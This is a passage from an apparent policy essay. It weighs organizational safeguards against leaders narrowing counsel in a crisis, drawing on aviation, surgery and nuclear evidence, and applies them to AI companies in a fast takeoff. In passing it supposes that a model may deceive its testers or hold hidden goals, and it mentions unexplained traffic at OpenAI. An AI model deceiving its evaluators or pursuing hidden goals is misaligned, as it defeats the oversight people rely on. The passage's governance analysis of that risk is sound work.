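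These studies compare past decisions and don't test what happens when a leader adopts multiple advocacy. Historians may also look harder for mistakes in decisions that ended badly, which would exaggerate the link. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviewed three decades of research and concluded that practices like George's had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that leaders had used them so unevenly that they were hard to evaluate. It found that a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the preferred option, helps somewhat but is hard to use well.

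The method's main weakness is that the leader runs it and can end it at any time. George cites an account of Vice President Hubert Humphrey, who opposed bombing North Vietnam in February 1965. The White House shut him out of its inner councils for months, until he decided to "get back on the team". No one in the administration could make President Johnson invite him back.

### Teaching juniors to speak and captains to listen

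Airlines developed crew resource management training after accidents in which poor communication played a part. Junior crew learn to state concerns clearly and challenge a captain who seems to be making a mistake, and captains learn to ask for information and respond to it. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede, 2009) argues that such training can reduce threat-rigidity, but bases this on earlier theory and findings, not on a trial of its own.

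Crew resource management training seems to change how people behave. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge, but did not analyze accidents. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) covered 28 evaluations and noted that the true impact was still unknown.

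Many people also stay silent despite the training. In *Silence that may kill* (2012), 1,751 aircrew said they had kept quiet in half of the situations where they could have spoken up, mostly because they feared damaging relationships, feared punishment, or felt pressure to keep operations moving. An engineer who wants to delay a model just before its release could stay silent for all three reasons.

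Surgery provides better evidence on results, because deaths are common enough to count. *Lesson from the VA's Team Training Program* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2011) describes training at American veterans' hospitals. Staff closed their operating rooms for a day to practice challenging one another, then began holding briefings before and after surgery. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at 74 trained sites and by 7% at 34 sites that had not yet had the training. The program did not choose the sites at random, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap. Support from a hospital's leaders best predicted whether staff kept up the briefings.

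*Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, includes a randomized trial in which deaths fell in both the trained and untrained groups, with no significant difference between them. The result was very uncertain, and training could have had any effect from a 62% reduction in the odds of death to a 72% increase. The reviewers blamed flaws in the trial's methods. In another study in the review, the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after training but rose to 1.5% a year later. An AI company would probably have to repeat such training often.

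The training mainly requires staff time and does not itself reveal secrets to outsiders. But a chief executive could ignore it in an emergency without formally suspending anything. A first officer can take the controls from a captain, but an AI engineer usually has no equivalent power.

### Letting experts outrank executives

High-reliability organizations, such as well-run nuclear plants, do dangerous work with few serious accidents. One of their habits, deference to expertise, is the opposite of constriction of control. Managers make routine decisions, but when something unexpected happens, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and returns to the managers when the problem is over.

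Toyota uses a similar rule in its factories, where any production worker can pull a cable to stop the line. An AI company could let the engineer who understands a strange log disconnect the model before calling the chief executive. This would save time and reveal nothing to outsiders. But the evidence comes mainly from organizations that already have good safety records, so it can't show how much this one habit contributes. A chief executive could also revoke the engineer's authority with a single order, unless a law or contract protected it.

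Cockpits and reactors resemble an AI company in one important way, which is that junior staff may notice trouble first. But the differences are large:

| | Cockpit | Nuclear reactor | AI company in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on what counts as failure** | High | High | Low, because experts disagree about the danger |
| **Reliability of the instruments** | Usually good | Usually good | Doubtful, because a model may deceive its testers |
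| **Reason to continue despite a warning** | Delay and cost | Lost electricity sales | Fear of losing a race worth trillions of dollars |
| **Experience with the problem** | Many flights and past accidents | Decades of operation | None |

Engineers understand how reactors fail, so American regulators can require a reactor design to have an expected rate of less than one major core meltdown in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for an AI model with hidden goals.

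It is also harder to decide who the expert is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew more about these ideas judged the risk differently. A company that deferred to its best engineers might therefore get a different answer from one that deferred to its safety researchers. Companies would have to decide before a crisis who had authority over which problems.

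The habit of investigating small oddities may transfer better. OpenAI's engineers noticed the strange traffic in May, and if the company had treated every unexplained connection as a near miss, it might have held its audit weeks earlier.

### Which rules would survive an emergency

The methods with the most evidence are also the easiest for a leader to drop, and the rules that an outsider could enforce are mostly untested. Legislators could combine the two, for example with a law that requires the board of a government project to hear someone argue for stopping before it votes to continue.

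| Rule | Prediction it counters | Strength of evidence | Who could stop leaders from suspending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores, outside access and safety cases | Less information | Weak: a few useful discoveries during outside reviews | Courts, if a law requires disclosure |
| Decision register | Less information | None for AI companies | A supervisor, or a court if it becomes law |
| Two clocks with a completion rule | Less information | None: the delay at OpenAI shows the need, not that the rule works | A supervisor with power to stop the next step |
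| Supervisor inside each company | Narrower counsel | Weak: mixed experience in banking | An independent body, until the company leaves the contract |
| Board for a government project | Narrower counsel | Weak: nuclear precedents and expert interviews | Congress and the courts, if they find out |
| Divided oversight | Narrower counsel | Weak: argument and precedent | Congress, courts and the remaining agencies |
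| Multiple advocacy | Narrower counsel and familiar playbooks | Moderate for good process in general, weak for this method | Nobody, unless a law requires it |
| Crew resource management | Less information | Moderate for behavior, mixed for deaths | Nobody, because a leader can simply not listen |
| Deference to expertise | Narrower counsel | Weak: studies of organizations with good safety records | Nobody, unless staff have a protected right to stop work |
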